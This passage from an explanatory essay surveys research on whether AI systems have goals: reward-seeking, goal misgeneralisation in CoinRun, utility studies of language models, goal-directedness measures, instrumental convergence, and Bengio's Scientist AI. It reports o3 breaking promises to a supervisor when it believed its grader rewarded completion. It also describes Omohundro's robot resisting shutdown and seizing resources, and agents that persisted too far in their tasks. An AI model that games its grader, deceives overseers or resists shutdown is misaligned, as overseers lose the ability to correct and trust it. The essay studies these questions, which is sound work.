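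One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. The CoinRun agent is an example, since moving right always accompanied the coin in training. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce people who care mainly about that.

The reply is less convincing when the reward does not match the task during training. If an automatic grader makes mistakes, doing whatever it scores highly will bring more reward than doing the task properly. Training will then strengthen that policy, but only once the network has begun to follow it at least occasionally. Turner accepts that this could happen. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought as well. He expected such motives to be secondary, but acknowledged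 that he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a trained language model. This exception matters because such a model may already have been trained on a great deal of text about rewards and graders.

The forum post *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes a success metric from a target state, which is much the same as distinguishing a training objective from a represented goal. The coin was CoinRun's success metric, but it never became the agent's target state. A grader's approval could be both a success metric and an agent's target state.

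### When a model represents its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this with versions of OpenAI's language model o3 that were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and had no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents indicated that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

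| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. In Hinton's network, by contrast, editing the table of right answers after training would have changed nothing. The late version appears to contain a description of what the grader rewards and to use it to choose its actions, which is enough to count as a represented goal.

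The documents could have affected the models in other ways, for instance by making honesty more prominent. Højmark and colleagues think this explains why both early copies broke the promise less often than the original model. But the two sets of documents were closely matched, and the effect of swapping them grew during training. In a separate test on programming style, a model that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward was also much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. Its choices shifted by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

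The results do not show that reward was the model's final goal, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. Turner claimed that agents would not come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily". To test that claim, researchers would need to separate the grader's approval from all its possible consequences.

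### Whose goals are these?

The answers to the four questions differ between networks. In the CoinRun agent, nobody has found a part that specifies an outcome and guides the agent's moves. The agent has a separate component, called the critic, that predicts future reward during training. The critic's values were highest for positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. The critic doesn't choose the agent's moves, although its values look like a ranking of outcomes. The agent ran straight through the wall despite the high values beside it.

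Only the Sokoban networks clearly act because of expected results, since they work out where pushes will lead before making them. The maze network seems simply to be drawn towards cheese, since nearby cheese attracts it even through a wall. All three kinds of network cope with unfamiliar layouts. The Sokoban network also formed new plans when Bush and colleagues made walls appear and disappear during a level.

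It is harder to say who set the outcome here than it was for MYCIN or Pathfinder. People chose to reward the coin, but they did not choose "keep moving right" as the agent's aim. Langosco and colleagues arranged the levels so that the agent might learn this aim, but an ordinary developer could do the same by accident. The agent would then have a behavioural goal that nobody chose and that conflicts with the one its designers intended.

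Because the trainers didn't intend it, the agent's apparent goal of moving right is less obviously borrowed from people, but it isn't necessarily the agent's own. According to selection theories, a thing's purpose depends on its history, and moving right earned rewards only because the coin was at the end of the level. A selection theorist could therefore say that the agent's function is to collect coins and that it malfunctions when it runs past one. On that account, the agent's function still matches what its trainers wanted, even though its behaviour doesn't. An observer predicting where the agent will go next should ignore this function and expect it to keep moving right.

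## Language models: measuring preferences and goal-directedness

Nobody gives a language model a table of utilities like Pathfinder's, but a model asked to choose between two outcomes usually will, and researchers can infer a table from enough of its choices. They disagree about what the table describes. It could be a set of preferences that guides the model, a character the model has learned to play, or a by-product of the questions. Other researchers ignore stated preferences and measure how well a goal predicts what a system does.

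### How training could install preferences

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. In the first stage of training, pre-training, a program runs the network over an enormous amount of text and uses backpropagation to reduce a simple loss:

loss = −ln P(the token that came next)

The loss is 1.39 if the network gives the right token a probability of 0.25, and 0.69 if it gives a probability of 0.5. The resulting base model will continue a sermon, a bug report or a quarrel in the same style.

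The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations and then use reinforcement learning, with scores from people, other models or automatic checkers as the reward.

Either pre-training or post-training could give a language model preferences. People's writing is full of likes and dislikes, and a network that predicts it well has to predict what people with those likes would choose. Post-training then rewards some choices over others. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) suspect that pre-training plays a large part, because more capable models have more similar preferences and developers train them on much the same text. But they mainly tested chat models, which have gone through both stages, so they could not separate the effects of each.

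They showed that further training can change preferences. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Another language model simulated the assembly's members using profiles from US census data. On questions held back from training, the small model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

### Consistent and cyclic choices

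Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 one-sentence outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and tested 23 models on pairs of them. The researchers asked each model "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only the answers A and B. They usually asked each question ten times, and they presented each pair in both orders.

Suppose two models choose between three of these outcomes as follows:

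| Pair | First model chooses | Second model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Less poverty or a kayak | Less poverty | Less poverty |
| A kayak or $10 | A kayak | A kayak |
| Less poverty or $10 | Less poverty | $10 |

The first model's choices fit a utility scale, for instance 2 for less poverty, 1 for the kayak and 0 for the $10. No scale fits the second model's choices, because its preferences form a cycle. Less poverty would have to score above the kayak, the kayak above the $10, and the $10 above less poverty.

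Three pairs allow eight patterns of choice, two of which are cycles, so a model choosing at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles became rarer as models scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For the largest models, cycles made up less than 1 per cent of the triples sampled.

A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the researchers fitted a utility model that allows for noise. It gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ²:

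P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If the averages are 2, 1 and 0 and every variance is 0.5, the model should choose less poverty over the kayak 84 per cent of the time, and the kayak over $10 equally often. It should choose less poverty over $10 about 98 per cent of the time. Researchers can test predictions like the last one on pairs they left out when fitting the utilities. Such predictions were more accurate for more capable models.

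Other results supported the same conclusion. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its possible outcomes. Probes could predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

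Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". The consistency is real, but the probes are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a network that had only learned which outcomes people tend to welcome would also contain information that predicts these utilities.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most disturbing results came from outcomes that involve numbers of lives. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve:

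utility of saving N lives = a × ln N + b

They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. For example, suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, while b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, and so do ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

Mazeika and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

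The calculation can magnify small preferences. When two countries share the same a, the exchange rate is e to the power of the gap in b divided by a. If a were 0.5 in the example above, the same gap would give a rate of about 100 to one. An extreme rate can mean that a model strongly favours one country, or that its choices depend little on how many lives are at stake.

### Wording, order and the missing option

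Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that the results of surveys of this kind largely reflect how the survey is designed. They gave five leading models questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the presentation, for instance by reversing the order of the possible answers. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the populations of different countries.

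They also repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o. It again valued lives unequally when a four-point scale forced it to favour one side, but it chose "no preference" every time when a five-point scale offered that option in the middle.

This could mean that GPT-4o had no preference until the question forced it to choose, or that it had learned to give the diplomatic answer. Similarly, an employer who favours one group when hiring may tick "no preference" on a questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny any such preference if asked outright.

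Their paper came out before the criticism but partly answers it. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that the model expresses indifference by always answering A, and they show that averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit better. If they are right, a model that was indifferent between countries would have produced an exchange rate of one to one, so GPT-4o's forced choices must lean consistently, even if only slightly, toward some countries.

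They also found that the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version correlated strongly across seven languages and across changes in wording, labels and punctuation. This is weaker evidence that the exchange rates are stable, because two rankings can correlate strongly if both place an asteroid strike below receiving a kayak, even if they order neighbouring countries differently. The model had no neutral option in any of these checks.

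Tests from 2026 show that framing still strongly affects models' answers to some questions. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) put a voting dilemma to 82 models in two logically equivalent forms. The models chose one option 4.3 per cent of the time with the first wording and 68.8 per cent with the second. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term rewards. Relabelling the options usually made little difference, but changing the scenario around the choice shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and hardly affected others.

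*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the idea that the remaining inconsistencies are noise. Under the usual noisy-utility models, a language model that chooses less poverty over the kayak 84 per cent of the time, and the kayak over $10 equally often, must choose less poverty over $10 at least 84 per cent of the time. Language models break this rule in ways that sampling noise does not explain, even when the prompt and the order stay fixed.

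The paper's alternative is that a model has several rankings. Suppose a model answers each question from one of three rankings, picked at random:

1. less poverty, kayak, $10
2. kayak, $10, less poverty
3. $10, less poverty, kayak

Each ranking is consistent, but the model will choose less poverty over the kayak two times in three, the kayak over $10 two times in three, and $10 over less poverty two times in three. These preferences form a cycle. Cycles are rare in capable models, so a single ranking is still a good approximation for most of their choices, but not every departure from it is random error.

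### Do the preferences affect what models do?

A language model asked to choose between a kayak and $10 will receive neither, so the choice has no consequences for it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures to Celsius. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs like this than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, even when both kinds of job required the same amount of text. This aversion to tedium was stronger in more capable models.

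In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The researchers estimated that a model would choose the more comfortable of two otherwise similar questions about 86 per cent of the time. Nearly all the models liked best the questions that invited the sort of abstract reflection they produce when free to write about anything. Different models ranked the types of question similarly, with a typical correlation of 0.79.

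More capable models again had fewer cycles in their choices between questions. For work tasks, this trend was weak and not statistically significant once Wang and colleagues left out the models that tended to choose by position.

These choices do determine what the model does next, so they are good evidence of behavioural preferences about tasks. The origin of these preferences is less clear. Wang and colleagues doubt that post-training explains the aversion to tedium, because developers often reward models for doing tedious work. Pre-training might explain it, since people often complain in writing about tedious work, but the researchers had no base models to check this.

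Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving the lives of 1,000 people from a named country, if its entry won. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing this promise.

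| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks highly, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| A plea for extra effort, or no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on), or "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better, because a plea for effort improved their work. They wrote worse when the sponsor promised something harmful, which suggests that they did not ignore the sponsor as an obvious fiction. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid.

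The experiment shows that utilities estimated from a model's forced choices can predict its other forced choices very well without predicting how it goes about its work. A represented goal has to guide what a system does, and the ranking given by these utilities did not guide what the models did in these tasks. This does not prove that the models lack preferences, because a conscientious translator may work equally hard for clients she likes and clients she doesn't.

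### A formal measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. The measure is how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that the system optimises a particular utility function than by guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has four steps:

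1. Choose a utility to test, here 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Work out how mice of every level of skill would behave if they were optimising that utility. The formula is P(towards cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), where a β of 0 means moving at random and a very large β means never making a mistake.
3. Find the β that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is ln 2, which gives 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.
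4. Average the logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to each actual move, and subtract the same average for random guessing.

The formula scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. Fitting β allows a clumsy mouse to count as somewhat goal-directed. It also means that doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score.

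A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score 0.69 too, because the measure detects systematic influence on an outcome in either direction. An observer who doesn't know what a system might be optimising can search through many utility functions for the one that gives the highest score.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. A language model's answer to a question about global poverty does not change global poverty, so by this measure the forced choices in *Utility Engineering*, however consistent, are no evidence that a model is directed towards reducing poverty. The choices in Wang and colleagues' experiments could score above zero, because they affect which task the model performs.

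Another of their theorems shows that if a system's actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow must be at least as high as its score for next week. A high score on the measure therefore does not show whether the system pursues something as a final goal or as a means to one.

The result also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any system without randomness is perfectly goal-directed towards producing its own exact outputs, so scoring a language model on its own text would reveal little. The score covers only the situations tested, so the CoinRun agent, the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, would have scored well for reaching the coin in its training levels. MacDermott and colleagues accept these limits and describe the score as a measure of evidence. They computed it only for small grid worlds, and it may be impractical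 for much larger ones.

### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) reports behavioural tests of one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and an examination of its internal workings. The prompt showed the model a map of a grid, with characters marking the walls, the model's position and a goal square. The model had to reach the goal one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

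The researchers compared each move with the best available one. The model made an optimal move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. All its moves were optimal on open grids, but only 66.6 per cent were optimal in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as moving up and right.

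It also handled subgoals. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

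They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The better type of probe identified the contents of about 70 per cent of squares. It tended to blur the positions of the model and the goal, but its best guess for each was, on average, within two squares of the actual position.

The researchers used these reconstructed maps to test whether a bad move was a sensible response to a mistaken belief. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9 per cent were optimal on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is a promising way to separate the two, but the figure needs a baseline. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal, so some wrong moves would be optimal on an inaccurate map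 by chance.

Other probes were used to test for plans. A probe could predict the model's next move 66.5 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned in words, just before it answered, compared with 41.5 per cent before the reasoning. Predictions of the next five moves were entirely correct in at most 7.3 per cent of cases, which is far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing but too low to suggest a detailed plan.

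The evidence that this internal information controls the model's moves is weaker than for the Sokoban networks. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activity in a single layer with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was elsewhere, the model's choices did not change. The choices changed only when the researchers edited every layer at once, at the tokens that described the grid or just before the answer. The prompt also contained the whole map, so the network would be expected to retain some of it. As with the maze network's cheese channels, nobody has isolated the part of the network that uses this information to choose moves.

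### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such test can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the observer's chosen model of it, and other observers could choose different models.

Their best argument is that the same behavior can fit goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, something yellow or relief from hunger. All of these predict the same run. An observer has to decide which descriptions to compare before calculating anything, and the list of possible descriptions has no natural end.

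Experiments can shorten the list, however. Someone can replace the cheese with a yellow sponge or feed the mouse beforehand. Langosco and colleagues ran such a test by making a maze agent choose between a yellow gem and a red line. If two descriptions make the same predictions in every possible test, either is equally useful for predicting the system. If their predictions differ in a test that nobody has run, the answer is unknown but does not depend on the observer.

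The score also depends on the observer's choice of outcomes and setting, which researchers should state. But anyone who tests MacDermott's mouse for the same utility in the same grid will get 0.19, just as two people who measure a car's speed against the road will get the same answer. The score's dependence on this choice therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one in Rajcic and Søgaard's title.

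Some of their other examples are less convincing. They claim that, without further conditions, the measure makes any agent goal-directed towards things it can't influence, such as cheese that isn't there. But the measure gives such an agent a score of zero. They reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. The scores are equal because none of the behaviour is goal-directed towards the cheese. They also show that calculations become unmanageable when two mice try to anticipate each other. This is a serious practical problem for measuring AI agents that deal with people, but it doesn't make the measure subjective.

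They object to methods that look inside a system because different networks can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. The experiment does not support a conclusion that strong. If the two tasks call for different outputs, the weights must contain a difference that the probe failed to find, because only the weights determine what the network does with an input. Researchers have successfully read and edited the activity of individual networks, including the maze and Sokoban networks, although what they learn about one network may not carry over to the next.

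Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how agents behave over time in realistic simulations, though they do not call the measurements worthless. In a simulation, an observer can check for persistence without first listing possible goals, which would help to find goals nobody had thought of. The observer would still have to decide what counts as persisting.

### Preferences, a character or instructions

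Language models have preferences in the limited sense that they tend to choose some things over others, and many of these tendencies are stable enough to predict new choices. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that a single ranking of outcomes guides everything a model does, because framing can reverse some choices and models did not do better work for outcomes they ranked highly.

The model may instead be playing a character, which would explain the consistency at least as well. Mazeika and colleagues also had a language model answer as various American politicians. Its utilities when answering as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The same network can evidently produce very different rankings when a line of the prompt changes. The helpful assistant may be another such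 character, which post-training has made the default. Its ranking could be coherent and still belong to the character rather than the network, much as a novelist can give a miser consistent preferences without sharing them.

Wang and colleagues see a problem with this view, because a helpful assistant should not avoid tedious work. But a character assembled from human writing could be helpful and still find some jobs dull. A better test would have one network play many characters and check whether any preferences stay the same across all of them. The results for politicians do not settle this, because the model was prompted to imitate people who disagree.

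The best-supported explanation of what models do when given a task is that they follow instructions. Urging them to make an effort changed the quality of their writing far more than any outcome they claimed to prefer. GPT-OSS-20B moved toward the goal square because the prompt told it to, and the researchers could have given it a different goal by editing a sentence. The hospital robot's Bayesian network likewise worked toward whatever outcome a person entered.

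Instructions do not explain everything, as the detours to the useless key show. The late version of o3 also behaved differently on the same task depending on what it had learned about its grader. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had persisted too far in their assigned tasks, and it could not fully explain why.

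## Scientist AI: a proposal for capable systems without goals

Scientist AI is a design for a system that would answer questions about the world without having goals. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, proposed it with colleagues in 2025, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal, is trying to build it. Pathfinder's probabilities contained no goal without the table of utilities, but they covered only lymph node diseases. Bengio wants to keep probabilities separate from goals in a system that might know more than any person.

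### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro's claim that design makes no difference is a direct challenge to this project. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, lists neural networks, expert systems and Bayesian networks among the designs he has in mind, and argues that all of them will develop the same drives if they are powerful enough. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The argument has five steps:

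1. The robot takes the actions that it expects to produce the most wins.
2. It can't win any games after someone switches it off, so it tries to stop people from doing that.
3. If someone gave it a different goal, it would win fewer games of chess, so it protects its present goal.
4. Better software would help it in every future game, so it tries to improve itself.
5. More energy, matter and computing time would also help, so it acquires them. Nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care who gets hurt.

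Survival and resources are instrumental goals for this robot because it pursues them only to win at chess. Soar's subgoals were also instrumental, but Soar deleted each one when its impasse ended, whereas survival would help the robot in every game.

Omohundro also expects powerful systems to grow more alike. An agent whose preferences between three cities form a cycle could drive from one to the next forever and gain nothing. He thinks a system that can rewrite itself would remove such inconsistencies and write its goals as an explicit utility function. On this view, even a neural network that started without a table like Pathfinder's would eventually make one.

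Omohundro defines an AI as a system that has goals and tries to achieve them by acting in the world, so his argument about "any design" covers only designs with goals. The argument also requires that the goal concern what happens after the system has produced its output. If the robot expects to win 200 more games by disabling its off switch and none otherwise, it has a strong reason to disable the switch. A program that only computes the best move in the current position has no such reason, because the move is just as good if someone turns the computer off afterwards.

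A goal about outcomes isn't enough either. Pathfinder ranked what could happen to patients, but it could only recommend features to look for, and none of its variables represented its own off switch. The chess robot needs a wide choice of actions and a way to predict how they will affect it. Making a system more powerful might give it both, but it's not obvious that this would also give it a goal about outcomes.

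### Do most goals lead to the same means?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized Omohundro's argument into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that survival, resources and a few other means are useful for so many final goals that most intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that agents often don't pursue things that would be useful to have. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he would rather spend the time on other things. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by stopping to gather resources.

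Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and works out what it would be rational for her to do. In a single choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either one. With more options, or a series of choices, he finds three biases:

- Sia tends to choose options that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over several outcomes, so it is rarely extreme, while a certain outcome may be one that she likes very much.
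- She tends to keep her choices open. Suppose someone offers her ten prizes, one per day, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so nine times in ten she waits.
- She tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can choose between A and B if she keeps her desires, but will certainly choose A if she changes them. There are three possible results: A with her old desires, B with her old desires, and A with new ones. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three.

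None of these is a bias towards staying alive. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she survives. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play roulette, because it leads to more choices. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but does not show that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

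Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about. An agent that survives can usually get the result its death would have produced, by doing nothing, and it can get other results too. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely to choose survival than death if nothing else is at stake. The roulette example doesn't contradict this, because its safe option removes choices that roulette leaves open.

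Tarsney also proves that we can't use power to predict every choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one in two and leaves each of the others at one in six. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other three equally should take the first option. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is one in two instead of one in three. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals can't tell which option the agent will find more powerful. This matters less if the agent has a good chance of almost total control, which would serve nearly any goal.

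In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler reject the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to it, because it no longer has that goal. This is a good reply to the view that changing a goal is irrational in itself. It works less well against the example of Omohundro's robot, which still has its goal when it considers the change and can predict that the change would mean fewer wins.

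A catastrophe would also require an extreme pursuit of power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money is useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI system would have to care so little about anything else that it would permanently disempower humanity to gain power. Thorstad doubts that the usual examples of faulty training show such extreme power-seeking. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. That answer is weak evidence of what a model would do, since models' stated preferences can be a poor guide to how they work.

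These critics mostly dispute what follows from having a goal. Tarsney's proofs exclude systems that value every outcome equally, because he thinks such a system effectively has no final goals and hardly counts as an agent. Gallow asks why an intelligent system needs desires at all, but sets the question aside. Bengio answers that it doesn't need them, and he intends his design to make the first step of Omohundro's argument false.

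### Averaging over theories

The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), has two main parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. The answer is a probability averaged over the theories, with more weight on those that the data support:

P(answer | data) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory)

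Suppose three patients on a ward fall ill (the numbers here are invented). One theory, with a starting probability of 0.2, is that a tap is contaminated. The other, with a starting probability of 0.8, is that a visitor brought in the infection. Staff then learn that all three patients drank from the same tap. This finding had a probability of 0.9 under the tap theory and 0.1 under the visitor theory. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the tap theory rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. If the chance of another case next week is 0.8 under the tap theory and 0.1 under the visitor theory, the overall probability of another case is 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.1, or about 0.58.

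A system that trusted only the best theory would have answered 0.8. Averaging is especially useful when a mistake could be dangerous. If a proposed treatment is harmless according to the tap theory but fatal according to the visitor theory, a system using only the best theory would classify it as safe. Averaging gives a 31 per cent chance of death.

The proposal combines Bayesian networks and neural networks. Each theory is a causal model, which specifies what every variable depends on, much as the arrows in a Bayesian network do. But Pathfinder used one graph, which people built by hand, while Scientist AI would have to consider a vast number of possible models, about anything that someone can state in words, mathematics or code. Nobody could list them all or calculate the sum exactly, so the designers plan to train a neural network to estimate it.

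*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design in more detail. The main network, the Predictor, can estimate a probability directly or, more slowly, by using statements suggested by another trained component, the Explainer. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might suggest a proof sketch. The Predictor would judge how likely the sketch is to be right and use this to estimate the probability that the conjecture is true. People could read the sketch as well as the final number.

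### Learning from people without imitating them

Bengio and colleagues think language models can acquire unintended goals in two ways. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate people, who have goals, and post-training rewards it for how its answers affect the people who judge them. Scientist AI is meant to remove both causes.

To avoid imitation, the developers would rewrite the training data to separate what people say from what is true. For example, a page from the Flat Earth Society would become a record that the society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would enter the data as facts. When the Explainer considers why someone made a claim, it must include the claim being true as one possible explanation. The Predictor therefore has to estimate whether the Earth is accelerating upwards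 separately from whether the society will repeat the claim.

The Predictor treats statements about goals the same way. A language model trained on a man's statement that he would do anything to avoid dying learns to write similar sentences. The Predictor should instead learn that a man wrote this, and look for an explanation of why he did.

Value judgments are treated the same way, so "Red is the best colour" becomes a record that a particular person said so. Bengio and colleagues would also record that someone said "torture is wrong", without assuming that moral claims are true or false. They do not promise that the system would discover moral truths. It might learn to predict very accurately which outcomes people value, but that would not give it its own ranking of those outcomes.

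### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Removing the second cause means never rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers. This matters even if it is rewarded only for accuracy, because a forecast can cause the outcome it predicts.

Suppose a system publishes forecasts about a bank. If it puts the risk of collapse at 5 per cent, customers stay calm and the risk really is 5 per cent. If it says 99 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the risk really is 99 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate. Now suppose developers train the system on what happens afterwards, using the same kind of loss as for a language model, −ln P(what happened). The average loss is about 0.20 for the calm forecast and 0.06 for the alarming one, because a near-certain outcome is easier to predict. Training would therefore favour the alarming forecast, even though publishing it makes the bank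 almost certain to collapse.

Bengio and colleagues rule this out with a requirement they call consequence invariance. Each training run uses a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens because of the system's answers can affect that run. Developers can't use the accuracy of published forecasts to choose between saved versions of the Predictor. They may record what happened after a forecast, but they can use that record only as ordinary training data for a later system.

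This rule is easier to follow in one training run than over several generations of systems. If a company kept using whichever training recipe had produced its most successful forecasts, it would be selecting systems by their consequences, even if every run used fixed data. Bengio and colleagues also forbid using deployment outcomes to choose future Predictors, but the company's managers would have to obey that rule and would have commercial reasons to break it.

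Fixed data also doesn't settle which forecast about the bank to publish. The designers therefore treat publishing a forecast as an action. Someone can ask the Predictor what would happen if it published 5 per cent, and what would happen if it published 99 per cent. The scaffold, which is ordinary code written by people, then chooses between the consistent forecasts by explicit rules, such as picking the safer one.

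Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose drivers avoid a road if the published risk of a traffic jam is above 50 per cent, which reduces the real risk to 10 per cent. Otherwise they use the road, and the real risk is 80 per cent. The scaffold can then choose the forecast with the smallest error, which here is 50 per cent, too low by 30 percentage points.

Both forecasts are accurate, so choosing the calm one over the alarming one is a value judgment. In this design, the Predictor supplies only the probabilities. The people who write the scaffold make the value judgment, and others can inspect it.

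### Could training still produce a goal?

A network doesn't acquire the goal of reducing its loss just because training reduces that loss, as the family-tree network showed. But training can have unintended results, as it did in CoinRun. A network trained only to predict might develop a hidden goal and give misleading answers to pursue it.

Bengio and colleagues answer that a perfectly trained Predictor would always give the probabilities that follow from its data and starting assumptions, so it could not choose its answers to mislead anyone. Real training will be imperfect, but they argue that serious harm would still be very unlikely, because it would require either many false answers that are consistent with each other or a few enormous errors. To bring about a disaster, for example, a Predictor would have to keep describing each step as safe. They argue that very few of the possible networks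 with a given loss would make such coordinated errors, and that nothing in training favors those networks.

Their central theorem expresses this as a limit:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

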